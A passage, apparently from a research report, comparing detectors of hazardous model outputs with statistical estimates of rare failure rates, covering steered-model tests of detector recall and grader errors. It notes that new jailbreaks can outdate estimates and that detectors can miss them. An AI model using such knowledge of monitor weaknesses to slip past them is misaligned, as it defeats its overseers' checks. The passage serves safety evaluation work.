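Unlike an estimate of the failure rate, a detector can stop a hazardous output and identify the user who asked for it, even if nobody knows that rate. An estimate also applies only to the model and prompts that the developer tested, so a new jailbreak can quickly make it obsolete. A detector may miss the new jailbreak too, but it examines the prompts that users actually send.

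The estimation methods could also help test detectors, because they produce many examples of failures that are otherwise too rare to collect. A developer could run an ensemble on the harmful answers from a steered model and apply the importance weights. The flagged share of the total weight would estimate recall, both for each detector and for the whole ensemble. For a probe, the original model would have to reprocess the text, because steering changes the activations that the probe uses. The estimate would still leave out any kind of failure that the steered model rarely produces.

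Both detectors and estimates depend on a grader to recognise failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs as failures, direct sampling will overestimate the rate about elevenfold. Importance sampling has the same average error, but it comes from rare, large jumps in the estimate. In the earlier example with 500 samples from an unsafe model, a harmless answer has a weight of about 2, so a single false alarm would add 2/500 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. ALE is less sensitive to an isolated mistake. With 124 real failures and a slope of 1.7, one typical false alarm would raise the estimate by only about 10%.

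None of these methods corrects a consistent grading error. In one of the ALE test cases, a program had to reject a malicious file. In every failure that the researchers counted directly for two versions of the model, the program loaded the file with a safe function but did not handle the resulting error properly. The benchmark labelled these as security failures, although they did not show that the malicious code could run. The estimated rate might match the direct count perfectly without measuring the danger the test was meant to measure, and a detector trained on the same labels would learn to flag the safe function.
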